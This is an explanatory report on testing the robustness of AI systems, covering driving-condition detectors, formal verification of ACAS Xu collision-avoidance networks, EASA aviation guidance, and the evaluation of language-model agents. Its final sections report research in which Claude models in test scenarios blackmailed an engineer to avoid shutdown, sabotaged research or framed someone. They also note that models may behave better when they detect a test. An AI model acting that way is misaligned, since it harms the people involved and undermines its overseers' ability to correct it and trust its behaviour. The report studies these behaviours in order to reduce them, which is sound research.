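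It is harder to estimate how often conditions occur together. If 5 percent of driving is in fog and 30 percent is in the dark, the share in both could be anywhere from zero to 5 percent. It would be 1.5 percent if fog were equally common by day and night, but fog often forms at night. If the system fails in 10 percent of cases in dark fog, this combination could add between zero and 0.5 percentage points to the overall failure rate, and the upper figure would use up the whole threshold. The functions that link the properties in Wiesbrock's model therefore need checking against real records as much as the individual frequencies do.

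Frequency also doesn't measure harm. A needless slowdown on an empty road and a collision with a stopped car each count as one failure unless the tester separates them. Random draws will also never produce a condition that nobody included in the model, however many tests the company runs.

### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

Since no list of conditions is complete, a vehicle can carry a detector for inputs that differ from the training data. One simple detector checks how confident the driving model is in its answer, but it can miss an unfamiliar object if the model is confident and wrong. Another compares the model's internal numbers for the current image with those for training images and raises an alarm if they are too far apart. This can cause false alarms over harmless novelties, such as an unusual billboard.

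An image can also be degraded without being unfamiliar. If the training data contained plenty of glare, a new image with glare will resemble that data even when the glare hides the car ahead. A vehicle therefore needs to check how much its sensors can still detect, as well as whether the scene is new.

Testers can count how often a fog detector misses fog and how often it gives a false alarm. Suppose they run it on 10,000 short stretches of driving, 500 of them in fog. If it flags 450 of the foggy stretches and 190 of the 9,500 clear ones, it misses 10 percent of the fog and gives a false alarm in 2 percent of clear driving. About 30 percent of its warnings are false, and as with the sepsis alerts, that share would rise in a place with less fog. NHTSA has asked Tesla about the trade-off between false alarms and missed fog, and its questions cover every public update since April 2023 that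 aimed to reduce needless braking in poor visibility.

Even a low error rate doesn't show that the detector prevents crashes. At a failure rate of 2 percent, the driving system would fail in 10 of the 500 foggy stretches. If the detector's misses are unrelated to those failures, it should give a warning in about nine of the ten. But the densest fog could cause both the misses and the failures. All ten failures could then be among the 50 stretches that the detector missed, and the warnings would prevent none of them.

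Sharing cameras makes this more likely, because the detector and the driving system lose the same information at the same moment. Testers should therefore measure how often a warning comes before a driving failure, and count a warning only if it leaves enough time to act. In its letter, NHTSA asks for the times needed to calculate this: from the first appearance of the fog or glare to its detection, from detection to the driver's alert, and from the alert to the system switching off.

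## Aircraft collision avoidance: proof within a bounded domain

A collision avoidance system for drones needs just seven quantities to describe a meeting with another aircraft. With so few inputs, engineers can sometimes prove how a neural network will behave throughout a stated range of encounters, including those nobody has tested. Road tests of a car, by contrast, can only sample the images its cameras might receive, because there are too many kinds to list.

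### ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu advises an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. It gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak turn to the left or right (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong turn to the left or right (3 degrees per second). The advisory depends on the distance to the intruder, the direction in which it lies, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are no longer separated in height, and the previous advisory.

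Developers first stored the advisories in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which is large for certified aircraft hardware. In later experiments, they replaced it with 45 small neural networks that need less than three megabytes in total. Each network covers one combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation, and takes the other five quantities as inputs. It has about 13,000 parameters and 300 ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The network gives each advisory a score, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

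A table has a fixed number of entries, but a network also gives answers for all the values in between. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex* that such tests cannot rule out a wrong advisory between the tested points.

Physical inputs make a proof easier for two reasons. Engineers can write a requirement as ranges, such as a minimum distance and a maximum speed, whereas nobody can define "a cyclist ahead" as a range for each pixel. They can also divide the ranges when a proof is too hard. Halving the ranges of all five inputs gives 32 smaller problems. Doing the same for the 150,528 values in a typical ImageNet picture would give 2^150,528 problems, a number with more than 45,000 digits.

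### The first proofs

Reluplex searches a range of inputs for one that violates a requirement. If the search ends without finding one, the requirement holds for every input in the range. The ReLU units make this search difficult. Once each unit is fixed as on or off, the network is a set of linear equations, which the simplex algorithm can search efficiently. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex therefore delays fixing each unit as long as possible. Katz and colleagues found that fixing about a tenth of the units was often enough to determine the rest.

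Researchers used Reluplex to check ten requirements, some on a single network and others on up to 45. It proved that the requirement held in 130 cases, found counterexamples in 36 and ran out of time in five. The finished cases took about ten days of computing in total. Reluplex proved, for example, that one network always advises a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left, and that 42 networks never report "clear of conflict" in specified situations with an intruder directly ahead.

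Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 violated the same requirement, that "clear of conflict" must never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. The team later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so the fault lay in the requirement. Proofs also depend on the requirement being right, since they show only that a network meets it as written.

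Reluplex also rounds its numbers because exact arithmetic would have been far slower. The team monitored the rounding error but acknowledged that this did not fully guarantee the results.

### Four properties and the methods for proving them

The international standard for this kind of work is Part 2 of the ISO/IEC 24029 series, *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023). It has the user model the system mathematically, state the requirement in mathematical form, and apply a formal method to both. The domain must also be clear. ISO/IEC calls a domain bounded if it contains a finite number of objects, such as all images of a certain size. Its example of an unbounded domain is the set of all valid English sentences.

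Four properties from the Spanish guide also appear in the standard, and the table applies them to ACAS Xu.

| Property | Meaning | A question for ACAS Xu |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | How far the output stays the same when inputs change | Does the advisory stay the same if the measured distance is 50 metres off? |
| Sensitivity | How far the output varies when inputs change | How much can a score move if the intruder's heading changes by one degree? |
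| Relevance | How the inputs rank by their effect on the output | Does the direction of a close intruder matter more than its speed? |
| Reachability | Whether a system acting in an environment can get into certain states | Can a drone that follows every advisory still come within 150 metres of the intruder? |

A note in the standard describes a more sensitive network as less likely to change its output when an input change is informative. The intended wording is probably "more likely".

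Reachability takes the most work to prove because it concerns a whole flight rather than a single advisory. A proof therefore needs a model of how both aircraft move, and it holds only if they move that way.

ISO/IEC lists several methods. A solver such as Reluplex treats the network and a violation of the requirement as constraints and looks for a solution. Abstract interpretation calculates the outputs for a range of inputs at once. Reachability analysis follows the possible states of a system over time, and model checking checks whether any state of a simplified model breaks the requirement.

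### Interval propagation by hand

The simplest form of abstract interpretation is interval propagation, which replaces every number in the calculation with a range. Suppose a toy network has two scaled inputs, x₁ between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6, and calculates

h = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = h − 0.8x₁ + 0.1

Here y is the score for a strong right turn minus the score for "clear of conflict". A lower score is better, so the network ranks the turn above "clear of conflict" whenever y is below zero. The requirement is that y is below zero for every input in the two ranges.

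The smallest possible value of x₁ − x₂ is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and the largest is 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7. Both are positive, so the ReLU changes nothing and h lies in [0.3, 0.7]. Interval propagation then takes the extremes of each term in y:

lowest y = 0.3 − 0.8 × 1.1 + 0.1 = −0.48

highest y = 0.7 − 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.08

The range [−0.48, 0.08] includes positive numbers, so the result is inconclusive. But the network does meet the requirement, because substituting x₁ − x₂ for h gives y = 0.2x₁ − x₂ + 0.1, which lies between −0.32 and −0.08. Interval propagation gave too wide a range because it treated h and x₁ as unrelated. To get 0.08, it used x₁ = 1.1 to calculate h and x₁ = 0.9 in the next step, but x₁ cannot have both values in the same encounter.

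The method is sound, meaning its range always contains every true value, so a range entirely below zero would have proved the requirement. It is also incomplete, meaning it can fail to prove a requirement that the network meets, so an inconclusive result is no evidence that the network is unsafe.

A tool can deal with this by splitting the range of x₁. For x₁ between 0.9 and 1.0, the same calculation gives a highest y of −0.02, which proves that half. For x₁ between 1.0 and 1.1, it gives exactly zero, which is not low enough for the proof. Splitting that half at 1.05 gives highest values of −0.05 and −0.04, which completes the proof with three pieces.

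Another remedy is to keep the formula x₁ − x₂ instead of reducing it to a range, which here gives the exact answer at once. This is harder when the ReLU might be on or off. If its input z can be anywhere from −1 to 1, no single straight line describes its output, but a tool can still use the upper limit (z + 1)/2. Most of the best current tools combine such straight-line limits with splitting.

### What current tools can prove

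Researchers compare these tools in a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The limit was 116 seconds per question, and the fastest tools often needed only about two seconds. The hardware differs from what was used in 2017, so not all of the gain comes from better methods.

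The table gives results for α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, on some of the other networks as well.

| Networks | Parameters in each | Inputs | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety checks for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
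| Indoor object recognition | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is more than 10,000 times the size of an ACAS Xu network, but some of the questions about it involve changing only one pixel. The vision transformers are tiny, yet the winner left more than a third of the questions about them unanswered, partly because the designers of those questions had removed the images that a simple method could verify. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound with straight lines than a ReLU is.

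Proofs can also narrow the gap between the upper and lower limits on robust accuracy. For one convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN proved that, for 35.5 percent of 10,000 test images, no change of up to 8/255 per pixel could cause an error. It ran out of time on another 1.3 percent, so the true figure is between 35.5 and 36.8 percent. Training the network this way lowered its ordinary accuracy, and it classified only 57.2 percent of unaltered images correctly.

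No verification tool will be fast on every network unless there is a breakthrough in computer science. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, and no known method solves such problems in time that grows only as a fixed power of their size. One set of competition networks encodes logic puzzles known as 3-SAT, so a verifier that was fast on all networks would also solve all these puzzles quickly.

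The puzzles have known answers, so they also reveal mistakes in the verifiers. Four tools answered all 100 correctly, while the organisers rejected 14 answers from another. In the main part of the competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding tool.

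Anyone can catch a wrong counterexample by running the network on it, but a wrong proof is harder to spot if the tool returns only the word "holds". On one vision transformer benchmark, for example, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, but the designers had already filtered out the images on which they could find a successful attack, so the benchmark offers little chance of exposing a false proof. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is to require tools to produce proofs that other software can check. Until then, a manufacturer could run two independently written verifiers and investigate any disagreement.

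### Inputs outside the proved region

Many proofs cover only a small region around a known input. For the indoor object recognition networks, some of the properties to be proved concern camera movements of a hundredth of a millimetre. A robot moves its camera much further than that in normal use, and a proof for such a small movement does not cover the view from the other side of the room.

This objection mostly does not apply to ACAS Xu, because its main requirements cover wide ranges of distance, angle and speed. The requirements for the control-system networks in the table are even broader, covering every state within the limits of the system, and the best tools settled all 12. Verification of networks with few inputs therefore does not have to be restricted to small regions.

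Engineers can also cover a larger domain piece by piece. Dividing each of the five ACAS Xu inputs into ten ranges gives 100,000 boxes. At two seconds per box, checking one network would take about 56 hours, and checking all 45 would take about 104 days on one machine or roughly a day on 100. Engineers would still need to specify the right advisory for each box. The old lookup table can help, but a box that crosses the boundary between two advisories contains encounters with different right answers and needs to be divided further.

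*DeepSafe* (2017) uses the data to choose which regions to check. It groups known inputs that have the same label, treats the space around each group as a region where every input should get that label, and uses Reluplex to check whether this holds. These regions are larger than ones drawn around individual inputs, but the method cannot find a region where nobody has collected data.

Nobody can cover the whole domain of photographs, so the objection mostly stands there. Local proofs can still be used to make statistical estimates. If a tool proves stability around 35 percent of a random sample of test images, about 35 percent of new images of the same kind should have this property too.

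### What the EU aviation regulator asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has to consider inputs that no proof covers. In a paper for a conference in September, EASA (2026) warns that AI systems can be sensitive to changes in operating context, data quality, cyber threats and model updates. It also warns that operators may trust a system too much or too little. Ignoring a correct advisory puts a pilot at as much risk as following a wrong one.

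EASA wants evidence that a system works safely within its declared operational domain, the aviation counterpart of the operational design domain for cars. The evidence should cover normal, abnormal and borderline conditions. Developers should control how they collect, select and label data, and show that the data are representative. They must also verify that the model is robust and that it generalises, meaning that it performs well on data not used in training. After deployment, someone must monitor the system for drift and declining performance. The amount of evidence should depend on the safety risk and on how much people rely on the system.

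None of this is binding yet. The AI Act affects aviation through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation law. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications in response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. EASA's page for the proposal describes the specifications as a basis for later use in other areas of aviation. According to *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025), a second proposal was due in 2026 to bring the general framework into the rules for each area. The list of recent work in EASA's September paper does not include that proposal. In June 2026, EASA also opened a consultation on a new version of its technical guidance, which adds reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error.

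The guidance sets objectives, but *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA does not specify the tools and processes for meeting them. A joint industry standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US, should fill part of this gap with guidance on developing aircraft systems that contain machine learning. The committee began work in 2019. In August 2025 it was aiming to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's page for the group, *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

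### Generalisation bounds and complete data

EASA commissioned a two-year project to find methods that could meet its objectives. The MLEAP Consortium, which included Airbus Protect, carried it out. Its report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), describes trials of methods on ACAS Xu, on software that transcribes air traffic control speech, and on software that looks for damage in photographs of aircraft.

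One subject was generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model can do on new data than on the data already examined. The easiest case uses n independent test examples that the developer kept aside. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ error on test data + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is 1.2 percentage points. Like the test score, the bound does not cover distribution shift.

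Bounds based on training data are much weaker, because training chose the network for its success on those very examples. One simple version allows for every network that the developer could have stored in b bits:

error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

An ACAS Xu network with 13,000 32-bit parameters takes up 416,000 bits. A developer would need about 1.4 billion training examples to reduce the last term to one percentage point. Researchers have looked for tighter bounds based on other features of a network, such as the size of its weights. The MLEAP Consortium warns that some of these measures correlate negatively with generalisation, so a developer who used one to choose between two networks could pick the one that generalises worse.

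ACAS Xu needs such a bound less than most systems do. Its lookup table gives the right answer for every entry, so a developer can count how many the network gets wrong. The network's behaviour between entries is still uncertain, and a formal proof can help there. Damage detection has no complete table of dents that a developer could use to check a network in the same way.

The consortium also looked for ways to measure how complete and representative a dataset is. It identified more than fifteen factors that affect this, including the technical requirements and other aspects of data quality. No method it tested could isolate even a few of these factors. The methods gave some useful information on tables of numbers and on images, but not on numerical representations of speech. An expert still has to interpret the results, so two assessors could reach different conclusions about the same dataset.

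This is a serious weakness in any rule that asks for "representative" data. The consortium advises using the operational domain to plan what data to collect and the trained model's mistakes to find what is missing.

### Deriving the operating conditions from data

Planning from the operational domain is possible only if someone can specify that domain. Experts can set separate limits on altitude and speed, but may not know which combinations occur, such as which landing speeds go with a given wind and visibility. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) propose deriving the domain from recorded conditions.

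Their method places a smooth bump, called a kernel, over each recorded condition. In one dimension, the bump around record xᵢ has the height

αᵢ(x) = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / (2wᵢ²))

where wᵢ is its width. The height is 1 at the record and falls towards zero further away. The method then combines all the bumps:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

A condition belongs to the domain if α is at or above a threshold. Suppose a drone has flown at 1,000 and 1,400 metres, and the bump centred on each altitude has a width of 200 metres. At 1,200 metres each bump has a height of 0.61, and together they give an α of 0.85. At 1,800 metres α is only 0.14. With a threshold of 0.5, the drone may fly at 1,200 metres but not at 1,800.

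The method sets the threshold using held-back records and a stated limit on how many valid conditions it may wrongly exclude. If the developer has examples of conditions that are definitely outside the domain, the method narrows nearby bumps until all those examples fall well below the threshold. The same data always give the same domain, regardless of their order, so a certifier can repeat the calculation. Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and on one real aviation problem.

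The result describes where records exist, which can differ from where the system is safe. The smooth bumps also fill in gaps between records. If something dangerous happens only at 1,200 metres and no record marks it as outside the domain, the method will include that altitude. It can also exclude a safe altitude because nobody has flown there yet. An engineer therefore has to review the domain before anyone uses it for certification.

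A domain of this shape also complicates a formal proof. In most verification questions, each input has its own range, so the ranges together form a box, but the combined bumps form a curved region. Engineers can enclose that region in boxes and prove the requirement for every box. But the boxes will also contain conditions outside the domain, and a counterexample there would not show that the network fails inside it.

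## General-purpose language models: undisclosed training data and open-ended use

A general-purpose language model accepts almost any text, so engineers cannot list its inputs as ranges, as they did for aircraft collision avoidance. Developers train the model on huge amounts of text, mostly to predict what comes next, and then train it further to follow instructions and behave acceptably. The same model can draft contracts, write software and answer patients' questions. Many models also work as agents, using tools such as web browsers and databases to carry out tasks in several steps.

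Three features of these models make the methods from the earlier cases hard to apply. Outsiders usually can't inspect the training data, so they can't tell how familiar a test is to the model, a problem that also arose with image models trained on web pictures. The models have no single intended use, because customers decide what to do with them. And a good answer can take many forms, so a tester often can't compare the output with an answer key.

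### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2025, their providers have had to draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. A summary might show that a model learned from medical websites, but an assessor would need far more detail to tell whether a particular exam question appeared on one of those sites.

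Providers have further duties, most of them in Article 55, if a model poses systemic risk. Systemic risk comes from the capabilities of the most powerful models and could significantly affect areas such as public health, security or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must then notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, test the model against attacks and protect it with adequate cybersecurity.

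None of these is an explicit duty to make the model robust, as Nolte and colleagues point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. Article 55 covers people who trick a model into ignoring its safety rules, but not a model that gives worse answers when users make spelling mistakes. Nolte and colleagues suggest the gap may result from difficult negotiations, since the first draft of the Act did not deal with general-purpose models.

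The gap is smaller for some uses. If a company builds a general-purpose model into a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool, the system must meet Article 15. A provider's risk assessment may also have to cover accidental failures serious enough to count as a systemic risk. But a writing assistant that misreads badly spelled requests is unlikely to fall under either rule.

Providers can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties. An appendix to its safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU. External validity means that test results also hold in real conditions. A provider that tested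 only neatly worded exam questions would struggle to show external validity. However, the requirement concerns the quality of the evaluation, so a careful test meets it whether it finds the model fragile or robust.

### American guidance

NIST has published voluntary advice in several drafts. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a January 2026 draft on how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results. Benchmarks are fixed sets of test questions that software can score. NIST focuses on what models can do but notes that many of the practices also apply to robustness. In the *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers asked NIST to go further. They wanted evaluators to run every task several times, reword the instructions, make some tools fail on purpose, and report the effects alongside accuracy.

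A second draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026), leaves more to the user, describing a four-stage method with which an organisation can design an assessment for its own needs. NIST is also piloting ARIA, which tests language models in varied real-world conditions and combines experts' notes with feedback from human testers, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. Customised tests are more relevant to a particular buyer than benchmarks are, but they make models harder to compare.

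### Rewording the question

An agent should do the same thing whether a customer asks it to "cancel my subscription" or "end my plan". Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested this on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked on 165 general tasks, such as finding information on the web, and on 26 customer-service tasks for an airline. Another language model wrote five new versions of each instruction with the same meaning. The score is

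R = min(accuracy with new wording / accuracy with original wording, 1)

If an agent completes 80 percent of tasks with the original wording and 72 percent with the new wording, R is 0.9. An agent that falls from 40 to 36 percent gets the same score, although it loses only half as many percentage points.

The team also changed the format of the tools' data and gave the tools a 20 percent chance of failing. Most models handled both changes well, but their sensitivity to rewording varied widely. The newest models generally did only a little better. Over the 24 months, accuracy rose much faster than a combined measure of consistency, robustness and the models' ability to predict their own success. That measure improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on the general ones.

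Agents can also give different results when nothing has changed. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times with the same wording and calculated

C = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. Suppose one agent always fails the same 30 tasks out of 100, and another has a 30 percent chance of failing each task. Both are 70 percent accurate, but the first agent has a C of 1 and the second can expect about 0.33. A company can keep the 30 difficult tasks away from the first agent, whereas the second could fail at anything. Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

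This natural variation makes a rewording test harder to interpret. If two runs with the same wording disagree on 12 of 100 tasks, and a run with new wording disagrees with the original on 15, most of the changes would probably have happened without the rewording. R also compares only the totals, so new successes can hide new failures, as they did with the blurred postcodes.

The airline results are imprecise because there are only 26 tasks, each worth almost four percentage points. At an accuracy of 70 percent, the standard error for new tasks of the same kind is about nine points. Running the same 26 tasks more often would hardly reduce it. NIST's February 2026 report, AI 800-3, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on all similar questions, and uses results from 22 models to show how to estimate the second figure. Buyers usually need the second figure because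 their customers will ask questions that aren't in the benchmark.

A language model's rewordings are also likely to be tidier than real messages. A company could add typing errors, half-finished sentences and irrelevant complaints from its own records, after checking that each new version still contains the same request.

### Scoring answers that can take many forms

Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but few people ask chatbots such questions. Testers often have another language model judge open-ended answers against a list of criteria. The International Network advises them to check a representative sample of that model's decisions against human ones.

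An imperfect judge can make a model look more robust than it is, for example if the judge approves 90 percent of good answers but also 20 percent of bad ones.

| | Original wording | New wording | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that are good | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Answers that the judge approves | 76% | 69% | 7 points |

With a threshold of 8 points, the model passes when it should fail. The judge's errors shrink every measured drop to 70 percent of its true size, because 90 minus 20 is 70. A tester who knows both error rates can correct for this by dividing the measured drop by 0.7. This works only if the judge is equally accurate in both conditions, so people need to check answers from both.

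Answer keys can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. With the faulty tasks included, the agents seemed overconfident, partly because correct answers they were sure of were marked wrong.

### Leaked questions and fresh variants

Benchmark questions often end up on the web, and from there in the training data. A model may then reproduce a memorized answer without being able to solve similar problems. An agent with internet access can also look up the answer during the test. To prevent this, testers can disconnect the agent from the internet and keep the questions or answers private. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which started in July 2026, tests models on data that their developers have not seen. Its first three tasks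 involve images from quantum science, genomics and public safety.

Testers can't keep a benchmark secret once it is public, but they can write new variants, for example by changing the names and numbers in a mathematics problem or composing new questions on the same topics. If the model does much worse on the variants, it may have memorised the originals, or the new questions may be harder. Testing a second model whose training ended before the benchmark came out can help to distinguish between these explanations.

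| | Public questions | Fresh questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under test | 90% | 78% | 12 points |
| Model from before the benchmark | 70% | 66% | 4 points |

In this invented example, the older model cannot have memorised the answers, so its drop of 4 points suggests that the fresh questions are slightly harder. That leaves 8 points that memorisation could explain. But with 200 questions in each set, the 95 percent interval for those 8 points would run from about −4 to 20, if the errors are independent. The tester would need roughly 420 questions in each set to be fairly sure that there is any effect.

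Variants that differ only in names and numbers are easy to produce, and testers can pair each one with its original, which reduces sampling error. But a model may have learned the format of the questions as well as their content. The International Network warns that this too can raise a score above what the model would achieve on unfamiliar material. Questions in new formats are therefore a useful addition.

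Questions from a private test can also eventually end up in training data, because anyone who tests a model through its developer's online service has to send the developer the questions. The tester can ask the developer to agree not to keep the questions or train on them, or can replace some of them after each round.

### Common and rare versions of a task

Even if no test questions have leaked into its training data, a model will have learned some versions of a task from far more examples than others. A tester can find out how much the model depends on seeing the common version by comparing its results on that version with its results on a rare one that takes no more skill. For example, converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32, while converting it to Réaumur, an old scale on which water boils at 80 degrees, means only multiplying by 0.8. If the question supplies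 the formula and the model still does better with Fahrenheit, harder arithmetic can't be the reason.

An outsider has to guess which versions are rare in the training data, perhaps by counting how often they appear on public websites. Choosing hard tasks instead does not solve this problem, because a hard task can be common. Rabanser and colleagues found no systematic link between the difficulty of their general tasks and the models' robustness.

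Developers can do better because they know what they trained the model on. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that nearly all the training that taught Anthropic's Claude 4 models to avoid harm consisted of conversations without tools. That had been enough for chatbots, but when the models acted as agents in fictional office scenarios, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The team concluded that the lack of harm-avoidance training with tools was largely responsible.

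Two further results support that explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that it had learned good conduct partly as a trait of the Claude character. Misbehaviour in the office scenarios also fell substantially when the team added tool descriptions to the training conversations, even though the users' requests stayed the same and did not require the tools.

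### Training for good behaviour

Robustness also matters for conduct. The level of performance to maintain might be a limit on how often a model deceives or harms people, and the change is a situation that its training did not include. Kutasov and colleagues compared several ways to improve Claude Sonnet 4's conduct. They measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of scenario, which tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The scenarios were published after the model's initial training, so it could not have learned about them from the web. The amounts below are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

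| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also discusses its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More scenarios of that kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Conversations in which it advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on scenarios like those in the test therefore worked very well on that test. But it did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which put the model in other situations. Anthropic had used this kind of training for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

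The advice conversations looked much less like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only had to discuss it. The model trained on them did best in an older version of the audit. The results depended heavily on the quality of the answers. When the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, misbehaviour rose to 19 percent.

Good conduct can therefore carry over to new situations, but developers can't count on it. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs. This material looked nothing like the test, yet it lowered the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent.

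A good score after training on similar cases can be worse for an assessor than no score, because the test no longer detects a problem that remains in other situations. The ImageNet-C paper discourages training on the benchmark's 15 types of image damage for a similar reason. Removing exact copies of the test from the training data isn't enough to keep the test independent, since the training scenarios in Anthropic's experiment were new but of the same type as those in the test. The assessor should reserve whole types of situation for testing and ask the developer whether it has trained on anything like them.

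Testing by someone independent of the developer would also help. Anthropic designed the training, the scenarios and the audits in these experiments, so all three may share the same blind spots. An audit also starts to lose its independence once the developer uses the results to choose the next training method.

A model may also behave better because it detects that it is being tested. The International Network advises evaluators to report any case in which a model's output mentions that it might be under evaluation. A model may also detect a test without mentioning it in its output, and researchers do not yet have a reliable way to measure this. Realistic scenarios reduce the problem, but assessors also need records of actual use to learn how a model behaves in use.

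### Assessing each application separately

Assessment is easier if the assessor examines one product instead of everything the model could do. Before the EU adopted the AI Act, Khlaaf (2023) proposed this approach in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. She would extend the operational design domain from automated driving to other AI systems and require a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general-purpose model. She points out that aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design for particular conditions and have no procedure for approving a generic vehicle.

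Her version of the domain has five parts: the application, the people involved, the components through which harm could arise, the characteristics that anti-discrimination rules protect, and the assets at risk. Assessors write down what could go wrong in each combination. They then rate each hazard by severity and likelihood, choose countermeasures and rate it again. In one of her examples, training data with too few dark-skinned patients could lead a classifier to miss skin cancer. She rates this hazard as critical and probable, the second-highest level on both scales.

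The estimate of likelihood is the weakest part of the assessment, because Khlaaf leaves the methods for estimating it to other research, and two assessors could easily disagree about how often a language model will give dangerous advice. Tests within the domain can supply some of the missing numbers.

Suppose a pharmacy wants a chatbot to answer adults' questions about the doses of 40 common medicines. Pregnant patients are outside its domain, so the chatbot should refer them to a pharmacist. A tester takes 200 questions and adds one detail to each. The numbers are invented.

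| Added detail | What should happen | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gives the usual dose | 190 of 200 |
| The patient's job | Gives the same dose | 188 of 200 |
| Severe kidney disease | Gives a lower dose or a warning | 140 of 200 |
| Pregnancy | Refers the patient to a pharmacist | 170 of 200 |

An ordinary medical benchmark would resemble the top row, and the chatbot would score 95 percent. The rewording test would resemble the second row, where the answer should stay the same. Neither test would show that the chatbot often fails to account for kidney disease, because a model that ignores all context does well on both. The last row measures whether the chatbot stays within its domain. In that row, 30 pregnant patients would have received an answer that the pharmacy never meant it to give.

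The narrow domain makes this test possible. Pharmacists can agree on the right response for 40 medicines, and the pharmacy can set a threshold for each row based on how much harm an error would do. It also matters whether anyone checks the answers. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds at 90 percent of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant to a person who reviews its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone.

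### Risks that come with the model

The strongest objection to assessing only applications is that some risks don't depend on what a company intends. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack will ignore the intended use of a pharmacy's application, and can use the same model through another service. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk reflects this view, since it refers to the model's capabilities rather than a particular use. A weakness in the model can also affect every product built on it. If each company tests only its own product, thousands may have to find the same fault separately, and some will miss it.

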